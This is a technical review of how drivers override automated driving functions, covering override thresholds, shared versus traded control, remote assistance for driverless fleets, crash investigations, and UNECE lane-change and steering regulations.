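Drivers can override the car gradually by stiffening their arms, but traded control needs a threshold at which the driver takes over. In the Delft simulator, drivers took over by applying a torque of 2 newton metres to the steering wheel or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its range. On a wheel of the same size, that torque requires a force at the rim equal to the weight of about one kilogram.

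A low threshold lets a driver take over quickly, but it makes accidental override more likely. A driver might lean on the wheel while reaching for something on the back seat, or knock it with a knee. Even holding the wheel firmly against the motor's turning force can cross the threshold, because the sensor measures the torque between the hands and the steering column whether or not the driver means to steer.

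An accidental knock to the wheel is most serious if it switches off the automation and the driver does not notice. If the driver's knee knocks the wheel and leaves the car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane at 110 km/h, the car drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after 1.6 seconds. With haptic shared control, the motor would pull the wheel back as soon as the knee moved away.

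Raising the threshold reduces these errors, but a driver avoiding a ladder then has to push harder. Engineers can instead require the torque to last for a short time. A delay of 0.3 seconds would filter out many knocks, but at 110 km/h the car travels 9 metres in that time. They could also lower the threshold when the driver is signalling or looking at the road, although a driver in an emergency may not signal.

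A threshold can also cause a jolt, like the sudden jump in the driver's share under Li and colleagues' rule. When the motor stops opposing the driver's push, the wheel can turn further than the driver intended. Van Dintel cites a design that avoids this by reducing the assistance gradually after the driver steers, but the driver then has to work against the motor for a little longer.

### What stays on afterwards

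Some assistance can stay on after a driver overrides the car. In the Delft simulator, steering or braking past the threshold always switched off the automatic speed control. It also switched off the steering assistance under traded control, but under haptic shared control that assistance stayed on at a lower strength. The driver could then keep it, return to automated driving or switch everything off with a button.

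If overriding the steering also switches off the speed control, a driver who only wants to change lanes to pass a lorry has to press the accelerator too, or the car will start to slow down just as it moves in front of faster traffic. Leaving the speed control on avoids this, but the car might then brake because it is still partly behind the lorry. Either design can surprise a driver who does not know which functions are still active.

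A driver who brakes wants the car to slow down, so speed control that accelerated again as soon as they released the pedal would undo the override. Keeping steering assistance on during braking makes more sense, since someone who brakes for a lorry usually still wants to stay in the lane.

Designers also have to decide when the automation returns. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' autopilot, the driver had to press the button again. In their haptic shared control, the driver only had to relax their arms. In the 2024 overtaking scenario, the assistance returned automatically after the driver finished overtaking. Automatic return saves the driver a step, but it can happen while they are still avoiding something the automation has not detected. For example, a driver who has steered round a ladder and is staying to the left of other debris could feel the wheel pull back towards that debris.

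## What the designs assume: one attentive driver and a plan of a few seconds

To intervene by stiffening their arms, pushing past a torque threshold or pressing a button, a driver must notice that something is wrong and have enough time left to act. Most designs for sharing manoeuvres assume both conditions are met. They are meant for one driver who watches the road, and they rely on a system that plans only a short way ahead.

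In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) argues that a car that questions its driver needs rules for how long it can wait and what to do if the answer is missing or ambiguous. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but older designs can be checked against the same two requirements.

The table also includes a controller from *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), in which a computer model simulates the driver. The controller predicts whether the driver's chosen acceleration would bring the car within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead or within 2 seconds of a collision. It then accepts the acceleration, gives the driver a hint or brakes.

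| Design | Planning horizon or time limit | Supervisors | Who starts a manoeuvre | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAVEit | End of the visible road; not stated in seconds | 1 driver | Driver confirms lane changes | Car stays in its lane |
| Conduct-by-Wire | A request lasts 10 seconds | 1 driver | Driver | Car follows the road and stays behind the lorry |
| H-Mode, Loose Rein | No deadline for the driver's choice | 1 driver | Driver | Car follows the lorry |
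| Ulm assistant | About 18 seconds from warning to obstacle | 1 driver | Car asks, driver chooses | Car stops behind the obstacle |
| Stanford system | A fixed number of steps; not stated in seconds | 1 driver | Driver | Car asks nothing and keeps to the manoeuvre it infers |
| Parallel autonomy | About 9 seconds | 1 driver | Driver | Car asks nothing and intervenes if it predicts danger |
| Hint-and-brake controller | One or two steps | 1 simulated driver | Driver sets the acceleration | Car brakes if the risk becomes critical |

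*SAFe-Copilot* also relies on a single driver. It waits until the driver steers or brakes, then selects the driver's plan or the automation's, or merges parts of both.

In the table, only parallel autonomy has a planning horizon given in seconds. Weiss and Gerdes define the Stanford system's horizon as N steps of length Δt but don't give values for N or Δt. The car can work with a short horizon because it keeps replacing its plan, but the driver needs to know how long a choice stays open.

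### Why plans are short

HAVEit's engineers required every trajectory to stop before the end of the area the car's sensors could cover because, as Flemisch and colleagues explain, a traffic jam or roadblock could be just beyond it. The planner also checked that the car could stop without a collision from any point on the trajectory, and it updated the trajectory whenever the sensors detected more of the road.

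This rule ties the car's speed to its sight. A car that brakes at a constant rate a can stop within a distance d only if its speed is no higher than

v = √(2 × a × d)

If the sensors have a range of 100 metres and the planner allows braking of up to 3 metres per second squared, the highest permissible speed is √600 = 24.5 metres per second, or 88 km/h. To drive at 110 km/h, the car would need a sensor range of 156 metres. If the planner allowed braking at 6 metres per second squared, 78 metres would be enough, but the stop would be rough for the passengers.

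Stopping within the visible region protects the car from stationary objects ahead, but the planner still has to predict what the faster car in the left lane will do, and errors in that prediction grow quickly. If the planner predicts that the faster car will hold its speed but it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the predicted position is wrong by 2 metres after two seconds, 12.5 metres after five and 50 metres after ten. In the lorry example, 50 metres is the entire initial gap between the two cars.

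Computing time also limits how far ahead a planner can look. A planner that tried nine combinations of steering and acceleration at every step would have to examine 59,049 sequences for five steps and almost 3.5 billion for ten. HAVEit's search method limited its computing time by not guaranteeing a complete path to the goal.

The polynomial method was much faster, but it stored its trajectory in a fixed amount of memory. According to Resende and Nashashibi, it spaced the points no more than half a car's length apart, so that the collision check left no gaps, and it stopped when that memory was full. For a car 4.5 metres long, a trajectory of 153 metres needs about 68 points.

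### How much time is left for an answer

At 110 km/h, a five-second plan covers 153 metres. If the driver takes three seconds to read the plan, look in the mirror and press a button, two seconds of the plan remain. Three seconds is quick, since entering a command took 0.87 seconds even in the last of Franz's studies.

| Length of plan | Distance covered at 110 km/h | Left after a three-second answer |
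|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 92 metres | Nothing |
| 5 seconds | 153 metres | 2 seconds, or 61 metres |
| 9 seconds | 275 metres | 6 seconds, or 183 metres |

In the Ulm study, the median answer by touch took 10.4 seconds, which is longer than any of these plans.

By the time the driver answers, the car has also replaced the plan the driver was shown. The planner for parallel autonomy recalculates ten times a second, so it replaces its plan thirty times if the driver takes three seconds to answer. The driver has then approved a trajectory for seconds 0 to 5, but the car now has one for seconds 3 to 8, and the driver has never seen the last three seconds of it.

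It makes more sense for a driver to approve a manoeuvre than a trajectory, because a manoeuvre such as overtaking a lorry can stay the same while the path changes. Designers have to decide how far the path may change before the car asks for approval again. If another car has sped up and overtaking now requires twice the acceleration, the driver might no longer agree.

The car can gain time by asking earlier. If its sensors detect the lorry at 150 metres, the car takes 18 seconds to come within 50 metres of it. At the start of those 18 seconds, before computing a trajectory, the car could ask whether the driver would like to overtake. That is too early to tell whether the left lane will be clear, so the car would have to treat the answer as a preference and check the gap later.

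Feng adds two conditions. The car must remain safe both while it waits for the driver's answer and afterwards. It should also ask only if the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the driver's attention and time. In heavy traffic, a driver may need those three seconds to look at the road.

### What a driver can foresee

Suppose the driver wants to leave the motorway at an exit 400 metres ahead. The car is 50 metres behind the lorry and could pull out now. If the lorry is 16 metres long and the car 4, the car has to gain 120 metres to be 50 metres in front of the lorry. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, this takes 22 seconds and 660 metres of road.

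At the exit, the car would be in the left lane with its rear bumper less than 3 metres ahead of the lorry. The driver would have to miss the exit or cut across in front of the lorry. A five-second plan ends too early to show this problem. It covers only 153 metres, and by then the car has moved smoothly into an empty lane and is still 22 metres behind the lorry, so nothing in the plan looks wrong.

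A navigation system can help if the exit is on the programmed route. For example, designers could stop the car from overtaking in the last kilometre before the exit. That would not help a driver who has just decided to stop for petrol. Drivers can also see brake lights on a hill far ahead, or a row of lorries with no room between them to pull back in.

Computing a longer trajectory would do little to close this gap. A nine-second trajectory covers 275 metres, still short of the exit, and the predictions become less reliable towards the end. The driver needs only a rough sense of how long overtaking takes to reject the manoeuvre, not a prediction of every vehicle's path.

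### Whether drivers keep watching

The driver can use this foresight only if they are paying attention to the traffic. HAVEit's simulator test gave an early reason to doubt that they would be, because drivers using the automation reacted late to events it had missed. However, Flemisch and colleagues report that the takeovers themselves caused no critical situations and that there was no sign of worse driving afterwards.

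The drivers who used the automation complained that they still had to pay attention while the car was driving, and said they would rather drive than watch for the moment when they had to step in. They also knew that they might become drowsy. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that the tested version either gave the driver too little to do or was not reliable enough for the driver to do so little. They mention promising results from a later version that was more reliable and involved the driver more.

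HAVEit's engineers monitored the driver's alertness with the camera and with signs such as how much the car wandered within its lane, which increases as a driver gets drowsy. This sign is useful only while the driver is steering. When the automation steers, the car's position in the lane depends on how well the controller works, whether or not the driver is awake.

The camera can still track the driver's gaze, but a person can look at the road without understanding what is happening. In an example from Feng, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready". The reply could mean that the driver understands the scene, trusts the car or is just being cooperative. Feng also cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it is unclear whether talking made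 them better at taking over.

Weiss and Gerdes see the same weakness in supervisory control that Marcano and colleagues see in traded control. Drivers who only choose manoeuvres give an input now and then, so they can lose track of the traffic.

### Meaningful human control

A driver may remain legally responsible for a car that they are barely controlling. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep control of automated systems, and responsibility for them, even when the systems carry out tasks on their own. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, explain its two conditions:

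- Tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one person.

A car fails the tracking condition if it starts to overtake when the driver wants to take the next exit. The tracing condition may not be met if the car crashes because of a fault that the driver was supposed to catch but could not have noticed in time. In practice, the driver needs the ability and authority to change what the car does, and has to know that they are responsible for it. The driver's understanding of the situation also has to be compatible with the car's model of it.

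George and colleagues studied how drivers experience this kind of control. In a simulator, 24 people aged 23 to 36 travelled along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, repeatedly overtaking vehicles going 40 km/h. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. Each person completed four drives with haptic shared control and four with traded control, and in all eight the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist.

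Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, a tenth of the threshold in van Dintel's experiment. Once the torque had stayed below that level for a second, the automation gradually took the steering back.

Drivers reacted later under traded control than under haptic shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also used more force and came closer in time to hitting the motorcyclist. The start of a reaction was defined slightly differently in the two modes. Under haptic shared control, it was when the driver's torque opposed the motor's, and under traded control, it was when the automation lost authority. This may account for part of the difference in reaction time, but it does not affect the time to collision.

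Drives with slower reactions received higher ratings for control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. Complacency might explain this, but it fits poorly with the comparison between modes, because participants seemed to feel more in control under haptic shared control, where they also reacted faster. George and colleagues suggest that an early reaction needs only a small correction, which may feel less like being in control than a late and forceful one.

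They acknowledge that feeling in control is not the same as having control. A manufacturer that asked customers how much control they felt could therefore prefer a design in which drivers react later.

Drivers' sense that the car understood them was also misleading, because the automation followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver. That sense weakened as the driver's torque and the motor's opposed each other more, so a well-tuned steering motor can apparently create an impression of understanding by itself.

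Most participants were students or worked in academia, and George and colleagues treat the comparison as preliminary. The experiment also provides little evidence about vigilance over long periods, because participants knew the automation might fail and met eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving.

In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, drivers expected the automation to fail sometimes and rarely hit obstacles that it could not detect. But some who used the autopilot button hit obstacles that only the automation could detect, probably because they had taken over when they should have left the automation in control. George and colleagues did not test this kind of mistaken override and recommend studying it, for example with a vehicle in the driver's blind spot.

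### When a passenger objects

A passenger might notice something the driver has missed. Suppose the driver has approved overtaking the lorry, but the passenger sees the faster car coming. In the designs in the table, the passenger can only tell the driver, who then has to react. Designers could give the passenger a button to object, but they would then need a rule for disagreements between two people as well as between a person and the car.

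The simplest rule is to cancel a lane change if either person objects. If each person overlooked a dangerous vehicle 10% of the time and wrongly objected to 5% of safe lane changes, and their mistakes were independent, both would overlook the danger only 1% of the time. They would also block almost 10% of safe lane changes. That is worth it when the car just has to stay behind a lorry for a while, but not when it has to leave its lane to avoid a ladder.

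But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Two people talking may both miss the faster car, and each may watch less carefully because the other is there.

Feng points out that a passenger in a driverless taxi can state preferences, ask questions and negotiate without having to be ready to take over. The car should therefore not treat the passenger's agreement as evidence that the road is clear. The passenger's satisfaction also does not prove that the car made a good decision. Feng cites a study of negotiations in which passengers rated the car favourably but tried to get round its refusal to speed.

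A request to slow down or stop is usually easier to grant than one to go faster, but stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. In a driverless car, the automation has to determine whether a request is safe, sometimes with advice from a person in an office.

### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Operators of driverless vehicles distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice while the automation keeps driving, whereas in remote driving that person steers, accelerates and brakes.

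In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how they use remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless lorry company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The table summarises Aurora's reply and those of five other operators.

| Operator | What remote staff can do | Who makes the final decision | If no answer arrives or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
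| Aurora | Give information or advice | The lorry | It makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's proposals | The car, which can reject, adjust or delay them | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | The car | It moves to a safe position or stays there, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The car | It goes into a safe state |
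| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Usually the car, but the remote operator during direct control | Not stated |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The car | It keeps driving and deciding for itself |

These companies' cars request help from a person and then check whether they can safely follow the advice, reversing the roles in Conduct-by-Wire, where the person requests a manoeuvre and the car checks whether it is possible. In Motional's example, the pick-up area is blocked, so the car stops and proposes a plan. The remote agent can approve the plan or suggest two lane changes to get past the blockage. The car does not carry out the suggestion if it detects an object in the way.

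Passengers' access to these helpers varies by company. According to Tesla's letter, riders can request help and talk to an operator, who can also change the destination. Motional's remote agents have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car, so they can't use them to notice that a passenger is objecting.

Waymo gives the most detailed figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). It reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drive more than four million miles a week. For each hour an agent works, the fleet completes about 340 miles of driving and 34 rides.

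The agents wait in a pool and return to it after answering a request, rather than watching particular cars. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that HAVEit's participants disliked. But an agent who joins after the car has stopped has not seen how the situation developed and has to work it out from what the car transmits.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that its remote agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most requests before the agent replies. Remote help is therefore too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not intend it for that. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that after a Waymo car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) and struck a student, a remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb.

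*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that none of the seven operators would disclose how often their staff step in, so it is hard to judge how much the cars depend on this help. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. But it does not give the total number of interactions, which could have gone up or down.

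The total matters because many cars share a few agents. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, only 25 agents are busy, so 70 are plenty. But if a power cut darkens the traffic lights in one city and 500 cars ask at once, the last of them wait three and a half minutes for an agent. A driver in the car could respond without queuing. The figures for questions and answers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the same event confuses many cars at once.

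The senator's report focuses more on the transmission delay. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance. When a stationary car is waiting for advice, the seconds a person needs to understand the scene will usually matter more than the transmission delay.

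### A wrong answer about a school bus

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows a gap in the operators' assurance to the public that their vehicles will not follow dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An unoccupied Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there were no crashes.

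The car had chosen the safe action by itself and abandoned it because of the answer. Its ability to reject advice did not help, because that ability works best when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as Waymo's letter describes. In Austin, the car had asked about what it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

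The senator's office suggests that outdated images or an agent without a US driving licence might have contributed. The licence explanation seems unlikely, because this agent was in Michigan and Waymo's agents without a US licence work abroad. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a cause. It has also been looking into several similar incidents in Austin. Waymo had already announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software.

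A person was there to assess what the automation could not, but also got it wrong. The same thing happened in the Ulm study, where some participants accepted proposals that a road sign ruled out.

In Austin, a wrong "no" sent an empty car past children who might have been crossing the road, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting unnecessarily. Waymo could allow for this difference by having its cars accept a single "yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "no". If each agent were wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases. Two agents looking at the same unclear picture would probably make the same mistake more often than that, but the car was already stationary and could have waited for the bus to leave.

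## Override in cars on sale and in the rules that govern them

Nobody on board the Waymo in Austin could have stopped it. In cars sold to the public, automated lane changes are usually a Level 2 function, so the driver has to watch the road and stays responsible for what the car does. Carmakers differ in how much of the decision to change lanes they leave to the driver, and the rules allow most of these differences.

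### Who starts the lane change

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. UNECE's vehicle regulations apply in the EU and many other countries. Paragraph 5.3.7.2 of Regulation No 171 distinguishes manoeuvres by how they start.

| | Driver-initiated | Driver-confirmed | System-initiated |
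|---|---|---|---|
| How overtaking the lorry begins | The driver commands it unprompted | The car proposes it and the driver confirms | The car announces it and pulls out |
| If the driver does nothing | The car stays behind the lorry | The car stays behind the lorry | The car overtakes |
| Time for the driver | No limit | Enough to confirm | At least 3 seconds' notice where possible |
| Traffic rules | The driver has to check them | The car should aim not to propose a violation | The car's design must follow them |

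A driver-confirmed lane change needs the driver's consent, while a system-initiated one goes ahead unless the driver vetoes it. Even after the driver confirms, the car may change lanes only if the lane is still free and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. For example, if the car proposed the change to pass a lorry that then takes an exit, it has to cancel the manoeuvre.

Three seconds' notice gives a driver little time to veto the car's decision, since the median touch response in the Ulm simulator took more than nine seconds.

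Carmakers have used all of these arrangements. In a Tesla with Autopilot, the driver starts a lane change with the turn signal. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot proposes lane changes, and since 2019 drivers in the United States have been able to turn off the confirmation step. The 2023 BMW 5 Series can propose a lane change, which the driver confirms by looking at the door mirror. General Motors (GM) enabled its Super Cruise system to start lane changes by itself in 2022 models, and Mercedes-Benz introduced a similar function in North America in 2023.

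In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, recommends that partially automated cars should not change lanes or overtake without the driver's input. It also recommends that the cars respond to the driver's steering while automatically keeping to the lane.

### What happens when the driver steers

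Drivers passing a lorry often move slightly left in their lane to leave more room. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four systems, in vehicles up to model year 2023, responded to this movement.

| System | Response to steering within the lane | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring stops until the driver reactivates it | Not allowed |
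| GM Super Cruise | Lane centring stops, and can return once the driver has re-centred the car and stopped steering | Allowed under certain conditions |
| Ford BlueCruise | Lane centring stays on | Allowed under certain conditions |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on | Not allowed |

IIHS calls the Ford and Nissan systems cooperative. In all four systems, pressing the accelerator overrode the automation until the driver released the pedal, and pressing the brake switched it off.

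In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) examined whether the difference in steering affects what drivers are willing to do. Between August 2023 and March 2024, they surveyed 1,260 owners online, about 315 for each make, who all used the automation regularly. To take part, owners had to find three pieces of information on a picture of the dashboard. Another 1,491 people failed this test.

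The owners watched a video of a car moving from one side of its lane to the other and said how their own system would respond. Most owners of each make thought their system would stay on, so many Tesla and GM owners were wrong about what happens when they steer.

The owners then watched three films of motorway driving from behind the wheel of a car of their own make. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer driving along the lane marking. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. The table gives the answers for the third film, assuming the owner let the automation pass.

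| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Would have two hands on the wheel | 75% | 74% | 73% | 80% |

Mueller and colleagues compared the two groups after allowing for how each person would steer without the automation. Owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side (95% confidence interval 12 to 46%). They were also 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel (22 to 67%), after allowing for how often they generally drove hands-free. This second difference is small in percentage points, since about 10% of Tesla and GM owners and 5% of the others said they would have no hands on the wheel. On the empty road, the groups hardly differed in where they would keep their hands.

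In the IIHS article, Mueller says one possible explanation for the results is that drivers avoid steering because "it's a pain to reactivate the system". This fits the Tesla owners best. But people who like to steer may also choose different cars from people who don't, and a survey cannot fully separate the two explanations. The respondents were also at a screen, reporting what they intended to do.

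In the same survey, only 13 to 18% of owners, depending on the make, preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66 to 76% preferred to let the system handle things. But an earlier IIHS consumer survey, reported in *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, found that drivers seemed to prefer functions that keep them engaged. The owner survey included only regular users, who may have grown used to doing less.

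According to Mueller and colleagues, some lane centring systems that stay on while the driver steers resist so strongly that drivers complain of having to fight them. Some makers have the resistance start high and fall quickly as the driver keeps turning the wheel. The survey could not measure how much resistance drivers accept.

### Steering override in Tesla's Autopilot

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside 377 of them because Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant, another vehicle was at fault, or the evidence was inconclusive.

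In 111 of the remaining crashes, the driver seemed to have overridden the steering without meaning to or without noticing. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The accidental knee knock described earlier is therefore a hazard, although NHTSA also blames inattention, since an alert driver would notice the car leaving its lane.

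Autopilot also resisted drivers who steered deliberately and then switched off, which NHTSA thinks can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other makers' systems that the agency tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. IIHS sets a stricter standard for cooperative steering, which requires lane centring to stay on throughout.

Tesla's steering assistance resisted the driver turning the wheel, then switched off completely once overridden. The design therefore had the drawbacks of both a high override threshold and a low one. An accidental knock of the wheel would have mattered less if the assistance had come back when the driver stopped turning.

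Most of the serious harm happened when drivers did not override the car. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Hazard visible before the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
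| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds, enough time to brake or steer. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could tell how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for paying attention.

The figures do not show how often such crashes happen per kilometre. Tesla's data mostly cover crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and other makers collect less data automatically, so the number of reports is a poor way to compare makers. NHTSA relied instead on how the crashes unfolded.

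Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot in December 2023, conceding that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, citing 20 crashes.

### How much force an override may take

Regulation 171 gives the driver's input priority over the automation's at every control. Under paragraph 5.5.3.4, braking harder than the car does overrides the speed control, which must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. Accelerating harder than the car does also overrides the speed control, but it resumes afterwards. Any steering by the driver overrides the automatic steering, and overriding it must not take more than 50 newtons of force at the wheel.

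A force of 50 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimetre steering wheel produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres, nearly five times what drivers needed in the Delft simulator. In the 2024 experiment by Marcano and colleagues, the motor that steered drivers away from a motorcycle pushed with up to 63 newtons, which is more than a driver control assistance system may require a driver to overcome.

The limit is a maximum, and the paragraph sets no minimum force or duration. A car whose steering assistance switched off after a light knock to the wheel would therefore comply. The regulation addresses this danger only through a general requirement that the car remain controllable when the system switches off. Paragraph 5.5.3.4.1.5 covers a similar danger more specifically. If a driver accelerates beyond the speed at which the car may assist, the maker must prevent a dangerous gap in control, for example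 by keeping the steering assistance on while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Under the regulation, the system "may" remain active after an override. Both the Ford and Tesla designs fit that wording, so the regulation leaves open the choice that IIHS considers important. It requires makers to explain free of charge how to override the system, but its introduction states that nobody can guarantee that drivers read or understand the explanation. The survey by Mueller and colleagues suggests that many drivers do not read or understand it.

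Regulation 79, the older UN rule on steering, sets the same 50-newton limit for automated lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, dates its provisions for driver-initiated lane changes to the 03 series of amendments, from 2018. A series is a new version of a regulation, and supplements make smaller changes within it. Older versions remain in use. For example, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces the 02 series, which predates automated lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026), by September 2026 a UN working party was approving supplements to the 03 and 04 series, and a 05 series also existed.

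Regulation 79 has specific requirements for each function, whereas Regulation 171 sets general ones and requires carmakers to show how their design meets them. Carmakers can therefore gain approval under Regulation 171 for functions that the 03 series of amendments to Regulation 79 would not allow.

### The lorry example under Regulation 171

The regulation also determines when a car may carry out the lane change that the driver wants. A lane change must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared to stay at least one second behind. If v is the automated car's speed, Δv is how much faster the other car is and A is a reaction time, the smallest permissible gap is

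gap = v × 1 s + Δv × A + Δv² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²)

A is 0.4 seconds if the automated car has had the other car in full view for a second while moving towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. If the automated car is behind the lorry at 110 km/h and the faster car is doing 130, the gap between the two cars must be at least 30.6 + 2.2 + 5.1 = 38 metres when the automated car's front wheel crosses the line.

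The faster car is 50 metres behind. The automated car normally has to signal for at least three seconds before it crosses the line, and in that time the gap shrinks to 33 metres, so it has to wait unless it speeds up while signalling. If both cars hold their speeds, the faster car would have to be 55 metres behind when the signal comes on for it to cross. Vanholme's planner reached the same decision with different numbers.

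A car has more freedom when the driver commands a lane change than when the car proposes one. If the car proposes it, the car should aim not to make an approaching driver brake at all, unless the traffic makes this necessary. A driver who wants to use a tight gap therefore has to command the lane change instead of waiting for the car to propose it.

When the sensors detect no vehicle, the car must still assume that one is approaching at the edge of their range, much like Vanholme's phantom, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. With a limit of 130 km/h and A at 0.4 seconds, the sensors must reach 38 metres behind a car doing 110 km/h, and 50 metres behind one that has slowed to 90 km/h behind the lorry. If they reach only 40 metres, the slower car must not overtake, even when the driver can see an empty lane in the mirror.

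Under the regulation, carmakers should also design the car to keep the sideways acceleration from a lane change to 1.5 metres per second squared or less. A 3.5-metre lane change on HAVEit's polynomial then takes at least 3.7 seconds. A driver therefore could not choose the three-second version, even for urgent overtaking, but can still steer faster by hand.

### From confirmation to notice

The original Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, mentions system-initiated manoeuvres but leaves their specific requirements blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes the 01 series of amendments as a proposal to let cars start manoeuvres themselves, operate without asking the driver to hold the wheel, or both. That series took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the regulation's Spanish edition.

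The 02 series of the rules goes further by allowing manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on all other roads, including city streets. ETSC, which campaigns for safer roads, considers the change risky.

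GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes minutes of the UN working party's January meeting, where some governments also raised doubts. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety faults. Norway welcomed stricter driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

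The contracting governments adopted the amendment, the 02 series, in June despite the doubts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). They normally have six months after notification to object, so the amendment cannot take effect before the end of 2026. The working party has also submitted supplements to the earlier versions for a vote in November.

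Norway is concerned about responsibility as well as technology. If the car starts to overtake and the driver has three seconds to object, the driver is still responsible for the result under the regulation. The monitoring rules therefore have to ensure that the driver is watching. Under the original version, a car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, strengthen the warning after three more, and begin to stop at most ten seconds after that. In the lorry example, the second warning would come when the nine seconds were almost over.

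The car is not allowed to start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged, which reduces the danger. However, the driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for a "sufficient duration", which can be as short as 0.2 seconds. Nobody can spot a lorry and a faster car and judge the gap in that time. UNECE acknowledges that current systems cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but not paying attention to it.

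### When the driver may look away

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car prompts them to take over. To prevent accidental override, it requires the steering threshold for override to include both a force and a duration. The car may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

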